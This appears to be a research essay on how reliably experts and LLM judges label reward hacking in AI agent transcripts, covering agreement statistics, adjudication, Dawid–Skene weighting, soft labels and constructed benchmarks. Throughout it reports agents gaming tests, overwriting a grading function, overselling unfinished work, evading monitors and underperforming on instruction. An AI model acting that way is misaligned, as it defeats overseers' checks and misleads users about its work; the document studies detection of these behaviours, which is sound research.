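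Richie and colleagues also tested this argument across a wider range of simulations of two raters and a statistical model. They varied how far apart the raters' thresholds were, how consistently the raters applied them, how much the raters relied on information the model couldn't see, and whether the model's predictions were noisy. The model matched the raters better than they matched each other in 46 of 54 combinations. It did worse only when it lacked some of the raters' information, and usually only when its predictions were noisy too. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen, who looked for evidence that agreement between raters limits how well real systems can perform, found none, and identified 20 systems in six papers that had exceeded that supposed limit.

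People may still believe that human agreement limits model performance because the two are correlated (0.48 in the simplest simulation) and because models fell short of human agreement for decades.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) is more cautious. It argues that a classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset, so nobody can conclude that it is actually better. This is compatible with the simulations, which show that a system can exceed human agreement for good reasons, but not that every such system does. In the example above, a detector that matched a single rater on 98% of trajectories would have to be reproducing some of that rater's mistakes.

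The choice of reference label also affects agreement figures. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed better with the majority label of three people than with the people individually, by about 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha. If a model's agreement with the majority is higher than the agreement between individual people by that much, the difference is therefore not evidence that the model is better than a person.

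*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. This is reasonable when the labels' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, because label errors then mostly lower its measured accuracy. The bound fails for detector B, which has a measured accuracy of 99% but a true accuracy of 95%.

If the experts' errors were independent, a perfect detector of objective misalignment would score an F1 of about 0.87 against one expert's labels and 0.99 against the majority label of three. Akter and colleagues' detector scored 0.794, so it still has plenty of room to improve. If the detector and the experts both relied on unusual action sequences, some of that score may come from shared mistakes, and the detector's true F1 could be lower.

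## Which labelling methods reduce the problem?

Experts disagree about reward hacking because they overlook steps in long transcripts, lack evidence, interpret vague boundaries differently, or want different things from the agent. No labelling method helps with all four causes, and several methods can raise kappa without making the labels more accurate.

### More detailed rubrics

The obvious remedy for a vague boundary is a more specific rule. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, shows how much detail such a rule can need. Transluce looked for two behaviours in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. "Overselling" means leading the user to think work is more complete or better tested than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work, for example by skipping a required review.

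Each rubric has a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. For monitor evasion, the judge lists the checks that apply to the agent's work, looks for anything the agent did to weaken one, and then excludes cases where the user knowingly authorised it. The researchers had a language model draft the rubrics and rewrote them by hand where necessary. They then tested the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions and revised them after spot-checking the severe verdicts.

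The rubric replaces one large judgment with several smaller ones, which settles some cases that would otherwise divide raters. For example, when an agent edits a faulty test, raters check whether the test can still distinguish correct code from incorrect code. They would therefore label adding a missing field to the test data as a repair and deleting the failed assertion as gaming.

Judges also mark a verdict as a "tough call" if the arguments on each side are about equally strong, or if they changed their minds while working through the procedure. One example is an agent that listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The flag warns users that the label could easily have been different. But under the rubric, judges shouldn't use the flag merely because a stricter or more lenient reader might disagree, so they would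 leave many disputes unflagged, like those in BaitBench's no-signal task, where two judges had different thresholds.

As a further check, a second model reviewed each session that the first judge had labelled severe. It argued that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. This check catches false alarms, which were their main concern, but it can't catch severe cases that the first judge missed.

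Transluce wrote these rubrics for an LLM judge and does not report how often people using them agree. The design is sensible, but it does not yet show that experts would agree more.

Even if agreement did rise, the raters might only have learned a convention. Suppose 100 trajectories include 15 clear hacks, 65 clearly clean runs and 20 partial solutions that happen to suit the tests. Without a rule, two experts each independently label a partial solution a hack half the time, and their kappa is 0.73. With a rule, the hacking rate is 15% if the rubric counts partial solutions as clean and 35% if it counts them as hacks. Kappa rises to 1 in both cases, so it can't show which rule is better.

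Existing rubrics conflict over which part of a run to judge. Transluce's judges assess a session at its worst point, so a later repair doesn't cancel an earlier breach, while BaitBench's judges consider only what the agent finally submits. Raters trained on one rule could agree almost perfectly with each other and still label the same run differently from raters trained on the other.

New raters could show whether the rubric conveys the convention, but not whether the convention is good. To help assess that, researchers could ask people who commission such work whether the agent did what they wanted, without showing them the rubric.

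### Settling disputes and discarding hard cases

Adjudication works best when one rater has noticed something that the others missed. In *OSReward*, which labels whether computer-use agents completed their tasks, three graduate students read each of 1,128 runs and wrote down the reasons for their labels. They were unanimous on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and agreed on a verdict for each. The written reasons gave them specific points to check.

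The roughly 800 hours of work come to about 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 labels that were kept. Reviewers who later re-examined 373 candidates for a subset of hard cases still corrected 18 labels (5%). The error rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since these runs were unusually difficult.

Joint adjudication also leaves no way to measure how reliable the adjudicators are. Two reviewers who discuss a run produce one verdict, so nobody can tell whether a different pair would have reached it. If the dispute was over a vague rule, their verdict may be a new convention that isn't in the rubric.

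The OSReward reviewers discarded 109 runs that still had quality problems. Discarding bad recordings is reasonable, but discarding disputed cases inflates both the raters' agreement and the detectors' scores. Suppose 1,000 runs include 150 clear hacks, 750 clearly clean runs and 100 borderline ones. Two experts agree on every clear case and guess on the borderline ones, and a third settles their disputes by guessing too. A detector catches 90% of the clear hacks, wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs and flags half of the borderline runs at random.

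| | Trajectories | κ | Detector's precision and recall | Reported hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 0.84 | 80% | 20% |
| Drop the 50 on which the experts split | 950 | 1.00 | 84% | 18% |
| Drop all 100 borderline runs | 900 | 1.00 | 90% | 17% |

The detector is the same in every row, so anyone who uses it on runs like the original 1,000 should expect 80%, whatever it scores on the benchmark. In the second row, kappa is 1 because the benchmark excludes every run the experts disagreed on. It still includes 50 borderline runs on which the experts happened to make the same guess.

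OSReward's figures show effects of a similar size. For the first round of labelling, it reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797 but does not explain the calibration. Pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time and about 43% of runs were successes, so the ordinary formula gives an alpha of about 0.66. If all 109 discarded runs came from the 282 disputed ones, removing them would raise alpha to about 0.77 without anyone changing a verdict.

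The benchmark keeps its hard cases and reports them separately, which makes the effect on detectors easier to see. The best LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is right on 89.7% of all 1,019 runs but only 69.7% of the 284 in the hard subset, most of which had divided the annotators. These figures imply about 97% accuracy on the other 735 runs, which is the score the judge would have received if the researchers had dropped the hard cases.

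METR faced a similar choice with MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for reward hacking, deliberate underperformance and related behaviour. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts, including all those labelled as containing one of these behaviours. METR presumed the other 8,229 were benign and estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, compared with 103 confirmed cases of unprompted reward hacking in the whole dataset.

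METR scores its monitors only on reviewed transcripts. This is sensible, because a monitor would otherwise lose points for correctly flagging a hack in an unreviewed one. The main scores also leave out reviewed transcripts with unrelated labels. They therefore test whether a monitor looking for reward hacking can separate clear attempts to bypass the task's constraints from benign runs, but not how it handles runs where the agent gave up early or hard-coded a solution.

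On this easier test, the best monitor catches 87% of reward hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of benign runs. Performance falls when METR includes the omitted runs, especially for reward hacking. METR mainly wants to tell bad behaviour from good, and it suspects that its monitor prompt was too vague. But some of the omitted runs are also hard to classify. MALT labels hard-coded solutions separately from reward hacking, while Gabor and colleagues count them as hacks.

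### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight, even if one is careful and another flags runs too readily. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates each rater's accuracy and the true labels together, without needing any known answers.

In this invented example, three experts label 1,250 trajectories, 250 of which really are hacks, with the results below. Expert A is right 90% of the time and experts B and C are each right 80% of the time, but the algorithm starts without the true labels or these accuracy rates.

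| Who said "hack" | Trajectories | Majority label | Probability of a hack, first round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 148 | Hack | 99% | 97% |
| A and B | 52 | Hack | 79% | 69% |
| A and C | 52 | Hack | 79% | 69% |
| B and C | 52 | Hack | 63% | 31% |
| A only | 73 | Clean | 12% | 12% |
| B only | 148 | Clean | 6% | 3% |
| C only | 148 | Clean | 6% | 3% |
| Nobody | 577 | Clean | 0.2% | 0.2% |

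1. Start with a provisional label for each trajectory. The majority vote marks 304 as hacks and 946 as clean.
2. Treat those labels as correct and estimate each expert's error rates. Each expert flagged 252 of the 304 hacks (82.9%). Of the 946 clean runs, A flagged 73 (7.7%), while B and C each flagged 148 (15.6%).
3. Use these rates to calculate how likely each trajectory is to be a hack. For the 52 that only B and C flagged, the odds are

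$$\frac{304}{946} \times \frac{1-0.829}{1-0.077} \times \left(\frac{0.829}{0.156}\right)^2 \approx 1.7$$

which is a probability of 63%. The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the votes, the second is the evidence from A's "clean", and the squared term is the evidence from the two "hack" votes.

4. Estimate the error rates again, this time counting each of those 52 trajectories as 63% of a hack and 37% of a clean run, and likewise for the rest. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

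The algorithm gradually gives A more weight because A raises fewer false alarms. By the fourth round, the probability of hacking for the 52 trajectories that only B and C flagged is below 50%, and it settles at 31%. The algorithm therefore labels them as not hacking, as A did, which reduces the number of wrong labels from 90 to 70. The estimated hacking rate improves more, from 24.3% under the majority vote to exactly 20%, or 250 hacks, when the final probabilities are added up.

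Step 3 multiplies the experts' evidence, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. For example, B being wrong about a clean run must not change the probability that C is wrong about it too. If B and C had misread the rubric in the same way and made all the same mistakes, they would always agree. The algorithm would then treat both as perfect and count A as wrong whenever A disagreed with them.

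With only three experts, the data usually can't reveal this problem. The model has seven unknowns (the hacking rate and two error rates for each expert), and the eight rows of the table contain seven independent proportions, so the model can fit almost any set of votes exactly, however the errors arose. A fourth expert would leave some data for testing the assumption.

LLM judges are often not independent. The ten judges in Hossain and colleagues' study provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. On the main dataset in Kohli's study, the algorithm was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0%. On the other three datasets, the best single judge beat every method of combining votes.

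Dawid and Skene's method takes little extra work if the project has recorded who gave which label and each rater has labelled enough trajectories. It suits raters who differ in care or strictness. It handles genuine ambiguity less well, because it assumes that every trajectory has one true label. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes it as treating disagreement as a nuisance. The method would classify an expert with a defensible minority reading of the rubric as a poor rater.

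### Keeping the split

A benchmark can also publish a soft label for each trajectory, which is the share of raters who called it a hack. This requires no extra labelling. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm, averages three yes-or-no votes per text, so its soft labels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The annotators disagreed on 16.1% of the texts, which therefore have soft labels of 1/3 or 2/3.

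To score a detector against soft labels, researchers have it predict a probability for each label and compare that with the raters' votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition built round this task. Two measures that *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) uses are the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a share $s$ of raters say "hack" and the detector predicts $q$, then for a yes-or-no label they can be written as

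$$\text{Brier} = (q-s)^2, \qquad \text{KL} = s\ln\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

Both are zero when the prediction matches the split exactly. If two of three experts call a trajectory a hack, a detector that gives it a 60% probability of being a hack is closer to the split than one that gives it 95%.

| | Detector says 95% | Detector says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the majority label | 0.003 | 0.160 |
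| Brier score against the soft label | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| KL divergence from the soft label | 0.396 | 0.009 |

When experts disagree about a trajectory, scoring against the majority label favours a detector that is confident in that label over a hesitant one. Soft labels, which record the experts' split, favour the hesitant detector, and a detector that is certain about such a trajectory can't get a perfect score.

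Soft labels may also help train detectors. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compares two models that look for arguments with an unstated part. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit cases, and a majority vote tended to label those as containing no such argument. Recall on the implicit cases was 0.608 for the model trained on majority labels and 0.706 for the model trained on soft labels. The training objective also differed, so the paper doesn't attribute the whole gain to the soft labels. Detectors of reward hacking could plausibly benefit in the same way, since their hardest cases also divide raters.

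*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that matching the raters' votes well doesn't guarantee a good decision. A company that wants to keep hacked runs out of its training data still has to choose the probability above which it discards a run. Soft labels also don't explain why experts disagree. A score of 2/3 could mean that one expert missed the crucial command, or that all three saw it and one thought it legitimate. In the first case, a detector that outputs 67% is reproducing one expert's oversight.

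Three votes also give only a very rough estimate of how divided experts are. If experts are evenly divided on a trajectory, three of them will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. The LeWiDi competition has a second task that extracts more information from the same votes by having systems predict the label each named annotator gave. Raters often differ in how strictly they judge reward hacking, so this task could show whether a detector has learned one rater's threshold.

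### Building tasks with known answers

The methods so far start with trajectories whose true labels nobody knows. A developer can instead build a task so that a particular result reveals a hack. BaitBench does this with planted shortcuts that raise only the public score, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does it with tests that contradict the instructions.

ImpossibleBench takes programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and real bugs in open-source projects from SWE-bench, then uses a language model to change their tests. The model either alters one expected answer or adds a test that contradicts an existing one. In one problem, a function should return 2, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written description and to stop and report any test that conflicts with it. An agent that passes must have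 broken the instructions, so nobody has to read its transcript to label it. With one altered answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

Such labels are particularly useful for measuring recall. When LLM monitors read the transcripts of successful hacks, they caught 86–89% on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. If experts had labelled the runs, some of those misses might have been clean runs flagged by mistake, but that is much less likely with these labels.

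But the labels are reliable only if the tasks are constructed correctly. Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the official solution and on unchanged code, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the tasks with an altered answer and 3.4% of those with an added contradiction because one of the two passed. They couldn't do this check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

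The meaning of a pass also depends on the instructions. In one experiment, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a looser prompt that told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, though it couldn't do both. Under the strict prompt, it passed 1% of the time. A pass under the looser prompt is weaker evidence of hacking because the agent had to disobey one of its instructions.

Some agents arguably pass altered tests without cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents almost never passed, and most of the few that did seemed to have written unusually general solutions that happened to satisfy the altered test. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated settings in Django, a web framework. It wrote code that gave the outdated settings priority, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. The code contradicts the task, but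 it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Construction provides much less information about which runs are clean. Zhong and colleagues used successful runs on the original, solvable tasks as a comparison set. When they read some of the runs that the monitors had flagged, most contained real cheating. The flag rate across the whole set is therefore only an upper limit on the monitors' false-positive rate. Failed attempts to cheat on the impossible tasks also aren't labelled as hacks, because the agent didn't pass.

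A second approach is to have a model write the hack into the transcript. Each trajectory in TRACE was written from instructions to portray a particular exploit, or an honest run that resembled one, so it had an intended label before anyone read it. Human review was still necessary, because an intended label doesn't guarantee that experts will find that behaviour in the transcript. The three engineers who checked the trajectories for Deshpande and colleagues had a kappa of 0.776 on whether there was a hack and 0.820 on its type.

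Another dataset shows how uneven construction can be. Researchers built it to test whether training on low-harm reward hacking leads to more harmful hacking. It has 8,993 model-written scenarios, including some where an exploit is rewarded and some where honesty is the best strategy. Contractors checked 50 of them and found that 22 of the 25 hackable scenarios (88%) reliably worked as intended, compared with 16 of the 25 non-hackable ones (64%). The samples are small, with 95% intervals of roughly 70–96% and 45–80%.

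All 25 of the hackable scenarios contained an exploit, and the three failures among them came from faulty scoring code. Of the non-hackable scenarios, three were hackable and another five were ambiguous. The non-hackable scenarios probably did worse because ruling out every exploit, including those the author didn't think of, is harder than including one that works. The main results of that research concern the hackable scenarios, so the errors in the non-hackable half matter less than the 64% suggests. The contractors divided the 50 scenarios between them instead of both reading all of them, so their checks don't show whether they would have agreed.

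### Why objective misalignment is harder to construct

Labelling by construction works well when a hack leaves a distinct event that honest work can't produce, such as passing an impossible test. This is easier for some hacks than for others, as the categories in TRACE show. Deshpande and colleagues distinguish syntactic hacks, which exploit the mechanics of the evaluation (such as deleting a test), from semantic hacks, which satisfy the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose (such as padding code with pointless comments to improve a quality score).

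Detectors are also less consistent on the more subjective categories. Deshpande and colleagues ran the same models three times. The verdicts were identical for programs that target specific test cases, but agreement was 70% for style manipulation and 57% for runtime manipulation, in which the agent alters the state of the system to influence a test.

Objective misalignment has no distinct exploit for a developer to plant. If the developer of a maze labelled every route over a certain length as misaligned, the label would measure route length rather than the agent's goal.

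Developers can sometimes train a chosen goal into an agent instead. They could train one maze agent with a green door always beside the exit and another with the door in random places, then test whether only the first goes to the door when they move it away from the exit. But the evidence would apply to the agent as a whole, not to a single episode.

MALT includes a version of this for language models. METR produced 1,505 labelled runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, for example by making subtle mistakes or imitating a weaker model. METR knows what the model was trying to do in these runs because it wrote the instructions. It then had another model remove any mention of the instructions from the reasoning, since a monitor could otherwise identify the runs by looking for those mentions.

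Examples made by prompting a model to underperform are less realistic. METR warns that they are often obvious, and it found no natural examples of the most severe kinds of underperformance to compare them with. A detector that recognises these runs can spot a model that was told to do badly, but a model that had learned a wrong goal in training might leave quite different signs. Experts would then have to judge its intentions from the transcript again.

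## Which claims can a benchmark still support?

In BaitBench, two LLM judges agreed that none of Kimi K2.5's 60 runs on the near-duplicate task was a hack. Their agreement doesn't establish that Kimi resists this shortcut, because Kimi logged no experiments in the half of those runs where the instructions ruled out shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues can't tell from the surviving files whether Kimi made little effort or its provider returned empty responses. They later repeated 17 Kimi runs across the three tasks, asking the model to assess each experiment as it logged it. Kimi logged experiments in every repeat, and a judge found hacking in 12 of the 17, compared with 5 of the 17 originals.

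The judges' labels on the near-duplicate task are perfectly reliable and probably correct under the rubric, since an agent that does almost nothing exploits nothing. But they shouldn't be read as evidence of restraint. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, call this a question of construct validity, meaning how far a benchmark's score is evidence for a claim about what it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the interpretation, not of the test. On this view, the same labels can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

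The gap between reliability and validity is clearest in automatic graders. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, with a grader that accepts any answer containing "Paris". The grader marks "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct every time. No agreement statistic could reveal the error, because there is no second rater.

Raters can also disagree about a concept that is real but has unclear boundaries. Caban and three language models independently read 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. They agreed well on which agreement statistic each paper reported, if any (α = 0.834), but much less on whether the paper had used a suitable one properly (α = 0.549). Depending on the rater, 60.7% to 84.4% of the papers fell short. Caban's own figure of 80% is therefore uncertain, but every rater put the share above half. The disagreement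 prevents a precise estimate, but it doesn't show that "misusing a statistic" is meaningless.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and this was common in alignment benchmarks. The reviewers also had trouble agreeing with each other. When they read 46 of the papers twice, their average kappa across 30 questions was 0.524.

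### From occurrence to accuracy

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that stronger conclusions from a benchmark need more supporting conditions. Claims in papers on reward hacking can be ordered the same way, from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Disagreement that defeats it | Evidence of agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs | Experts dispute every example | Independent experts accept the same few published examples |
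| It occurs at a given rate | Raters flag at very different rates | Each rater's own rate, on runs chosen without regard to the label |
| One model does it more than another | The order depends on the rater, or raters are more accurate on one model | Each rater's count for each model, and human checks on every model |
| One category is commoner than another | Raters confuse the categories, or miss one more often | Agreement for each category, and a table of which labels raters confuse |
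| A detector has a given accuracy | Raters disagree about which runs are hacks | Agreement on individual hacks, and labels whose errors are unrelated to the detector's |

A single clear case establishes that a behaviour occurs. METR's o3 run, in which the model replaced the grading function with one that always reported success, would show that reward hacking occurs even if raters disagreed about every other run. In the earlier example of rare hacks, two experts had a kappa of only 0.14, but both flagged five of the same trajectories, and one unmistakable hack among those five would be enough to support the claim.

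Readers must be able to inspect the examples, because a rater who wrongly flags 1% of clean runs will find about ten "hacks" in 1,000 of them. Even with the transcripts, readers may agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it, as with accidental overfitting on BaitBench's no-signal task.

The claim that a model never hacks is much harder to support. Sixty runs with no hacking are compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 5%, even if the labels are perfect and the agent attempted the task in every run.

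### A stable average with an unstable part

A reported rate of reward hacking can still be accurate when raters disagree a lot, as long as their errors cancel out. They won't cancel out if some raters have a lower threshold for flagging a run than others. On the no-signal task, the Claude judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the GPT judge 21.0%, so a paper can report only a range.

Prasad and colleagues' headline hacking rate is 57.1%, averaged over the two judges and all three tasks. They test it in two ways. Leaving out the no-signal task raises it to 77.5%, and counting only the runs on which the judges agree gives 57.9%. The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because the published counts show that two changes nearly cancelled.

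| Runs counted | Share from the no-signal task | Hacking rate, no-signal task | Hacking rate, other two tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,258 | 33.4% | 16.3% | 77.5% | 57.1% |
| The 1,177 on which the judges agree | 30.8% | 11.3% | 78.6% | 57.9% |

Dropping the disputed runs cut the hacking rate on the no-signal task by almost a third. It also removed more runs from that task than from the others. Because the task has a low hacking rate, reducing its share of the runs pushes the overall rate up. If each task's share had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen to about 56%.

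The disputed runs also could not have moved the average much, because there are only 81 of them (6% of the total) and a run flagged by only one judge already counts as half a hack. A stricter check is to settle every dispute in the same direction. The overall rate is 54% if a run counts as a hack only when both judges flag it, and 60% if one flag is enough. On the no-signal task, the same two rules give 10% and 23%.

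So the overall rate is fairly robust to the disagreement between these two judges. But we can't learn much from it about the no-signal task, and how far it generalizes depends on the mix of tasks. The no-signal task doesn't inflate the headline rate, as Prasad and colleagues say, but if half the runs had come from that task and a quarter from each of the others, the rate would have been about 47% with the same agents and judges.

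### Does one model hack more than another?

Comparisons between models are often more reliable than rates. A lenient judge raises every model's rate but may not change how the models rank. Researchers who evaluate search engines have relied on this for decades. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) describes work by Ellen Voorhees in which assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant to a search, but the ranking of the search systems hardly changed.

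*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports a similar test, in which second assessors relabelled the documents for 28 searches. It compares the resulting system rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Chinese documents, tau was between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the measure of search quality. Ignoring ties, that means 6–9% of pairs swapped places.

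A high tau can be misleading if some systems are so weak that any assessor would put them last, because people read leaderboards to compare closely matched systems near the top. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reanalyses a comparison of 75 systems in which rankings from human and model labels had a tau of 0.89. Removing the 15 weakest systems lowered it to 0.84, which means about 8% of the remaining pairs were ordered differently in the two rankings.

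BaitBench's no-signal task is a good test of how far this applies to reward hacking, because the judges disagreed most on that task. Each agent had 60 runs. The intervals below account for the limited number of runs but not for errors by the judge.

| Agent | Flagged by Claude | 95% interval | Flagged by GPT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 16–37% | 22 | 26–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 7–24% | 20 | 23–46% |
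| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 7–24% | 12 | 12–32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 6–22% | 14 | 14–35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 3–16% | 6 | 5–20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 3–16% | 7 | 6–22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 2–14% | 7 | 6–22% |

The two judges rank Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders, but both differences are well within the margin of error. Gemini's rate is 1.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet's under the Claude judge, give or take about 12 points, and 3.3 points lower under the GPT judge, give or take about 15.

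More runs would shrink the margin of error. If the GPT judge's rates over many runs were exactly 20% and 23.3%, a study would need roughly 2,400 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But that difference would still depend on the GPT judge's labels, and more runs would not show whether its threshold was right.

Claude Opus 4.6 hacks the most according to both judges, but its lead over the next few agents is uncertain. Of the 21 pairs of agents, the judges ranked 16 in the same order and two in opposite orders, and the other three involved a tie. Only three of the 16 shared orderings are statistically significant at the 5% level under both judges: Opus hacks more than GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Correcting for testing 21 pairs would put even those three in doubt.

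Over all three tasks, with about 180 runs per agent, the same simple test supports 13 of the 21 pairwise orderings. Opus has a higher hacking rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, Sonnet is above the last three of those, and both Gemini models are above GPT-5.4 and Kimi. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 are each above Kimi only. The test doesn't settle the order of Opus and Sonnet, or of the two Gemini models. Six of the 13 results involve Kimi, and they aren't evidence that it is less prone to hacking, because its hacking rate is 20.8% overall but 46.8% among runs in which it logged at least one experiment.

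These tests assume that each judge is about equally accurate on every agent. Prasad and colleagues checked for one violation, leniency towards a judge's own model family, and found no significant effect. The judges could still find some agents' runs harder to judge for other reasons. They agreed on 97.8% of GPT-5.4's runs but only 87.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In a related field, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges looking for harmful answers depended heavily on which model wrote the answers, and that many judges were close to random guessing. A paper that ranks models therefore needs some human labels for each model.

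Someone choosing a model also wants to know what it will do on their own work, not on three synthetic tasks. Kearns (2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*) makes this point about mathematical ability and suggests that combining many imperfect benchmarks can give a better estimate than using one. For reward hacking, this would help only if the benchmarks didn't all miss the same cases, as they might if their judges relied on similar prompts.

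### Is one category commoner than another?

A judge's errors are less likely to cancel when researchers compare categories than when they compare models, because they apply a different rule to each category but the same rule to every model. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Such judges would probably report more violence than unsafe advice if the two were equally common.

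In the reinforcement-learning study by Akter and colleagues, proxy optimization was more common than objective misalignment, and that comparison mostly holds despite disagreement between experts. By the earlier estimates, two experts would each label 143 episodes as proxy optimization and agree on 118 of them, while at least one expert would label 106 as objective misalignment. Even if every dispute were settled against proxy optimization and in favour of objective misalignment, proxy optimization would still be more common, by 118 to 106.

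Specification gaming's lead over proxy optimization is less secure. Each expert would label about 183 episodes as specification gaming, but the two would agree on only 165, while at least one would label 168 as proxy optimization. The order would reverse only if nearly all the disputes were resolved against specification gaming and in favor of proxy optimization. A different reading of the taxonomy could reverse it more easily. The circling boat fits both definitions, and if the experts had labeled 21 such episodes as proxy optimization instead, the order would have changed even with the same level of agreement.

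One comparison in BaitBench depends on a single agent, Kimi. Averaged over the judges, the hacking rate was 82.5% on the entity-overlap task and 72.5% on the near-duplicate task, with a gap of about ten points under each judge. Without Kimi, the gap shrinks to two points under the Claude judge and three under the GPT judge. Most of the apparent difference between the two shortcuts therefore comes from 60 runs in which Kimi may hardly have attempted the task. This problem can't be detected from the judges' kappa on the near-duplicate task, which was 0.941.

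### How accurate is a detector?

Label errors that cancel out in a rate can still distort a detector's score, as the earlier calculations show.

An accuracy score also depends on which runs it leaves out. Zheng and colleagues report that BenchShield, which uses records from the evaluation system as well as the transcript, separates hacked from honest runs with 96% accuracy. That figure covers only the 126 of 144 test runs on which it reached a verdict. It classified 121 correctly, or 84% of all 144. Of the 60 runs containing a deliberate exploit, it attributed the exploit to the agent in 50, reached no verdict on eight, and missed two.

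Declining to decide is sensible when the evidence is incomplete, and Zheng and colleagues publish the full breakdown. But the exploits were replays of runs that human reviewers had already confirmed as hacks, and the honest runs either followed reference solutions or were given guidance taken from them. The test therefore supports a claim about clear cases but offers little evidence about runs that experts would disagree about.

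### Should every category need high agreement?

One response to low agreement is to drop every task whose kappa falls below a minimum, such as 0.8. In BaitBench, this would remove the no-signal task, where kappa was 0.52. The headline rate would rise from 57.1% to 77.5%, and the benchmark would lose its only test of whether an agent admits that there is nothing to find.

A strict agreement threshold favours hacks that are easy to see. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this pattern in language tasks, where the examples that were easiest for models also had consistently high agreement among annotators. The creators of the image dataset ImageNet removed images whose labels annotators disagreed on. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this made the labels more accurate but may have made the images less varied. A reward-hacking benchmark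 built this way would contain plenty of edited test files and very little objective misalignment. Developers could then score well on it by training away the obvious hacks.

Caban gives the best reply. He cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated language models' responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, worse than chance. He argues that such a result shows the concept needs a better specification, and that lowering the threshold would be the wrong response. Publishing such labels as ground truth would give a false impression of precision, however important the subject.

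A contested category can stay in a benchmark as a source of examples, and perhaps as a basis for estimating, within a wide range, how often the behaviour occurs. It shouldn't supply a single correct answer for scoring detectors until its labels are more reliable. Removing the category altogether would keep unreliable labels from affecting a detector's score, but it would also hide the behaviour that most needs study.

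### What a benchmark paper should report

Current practice falls well short of this. In Caban's survey, 26 of the 55 papers gave no agreement statistic corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field may be lower. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

Readers could judge a benchmark's labels from the following:

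- **The rubric in full**, with its rulings on failed attempts, abandoned exploits and partial solutions. Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what the definition leaves out and measuring its components separately.
- **How the runs were chosen, and which ones the researchers removed.** *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a good model. Its researchers dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had given different labels. They then published the make-up of the dataset before and after, which shows that the mix of questions stayed similar but the frequencies of the labels changed.
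- **Every rater's original label for every run**, with a code for each rater. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that validity is hard to assess without data on individual items. With these labels, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and see who disagreed with whom.
- **The main results under each rater separately**, including rates, rankings and detector scores, with confidence intervals and the number of runs behind each figure.
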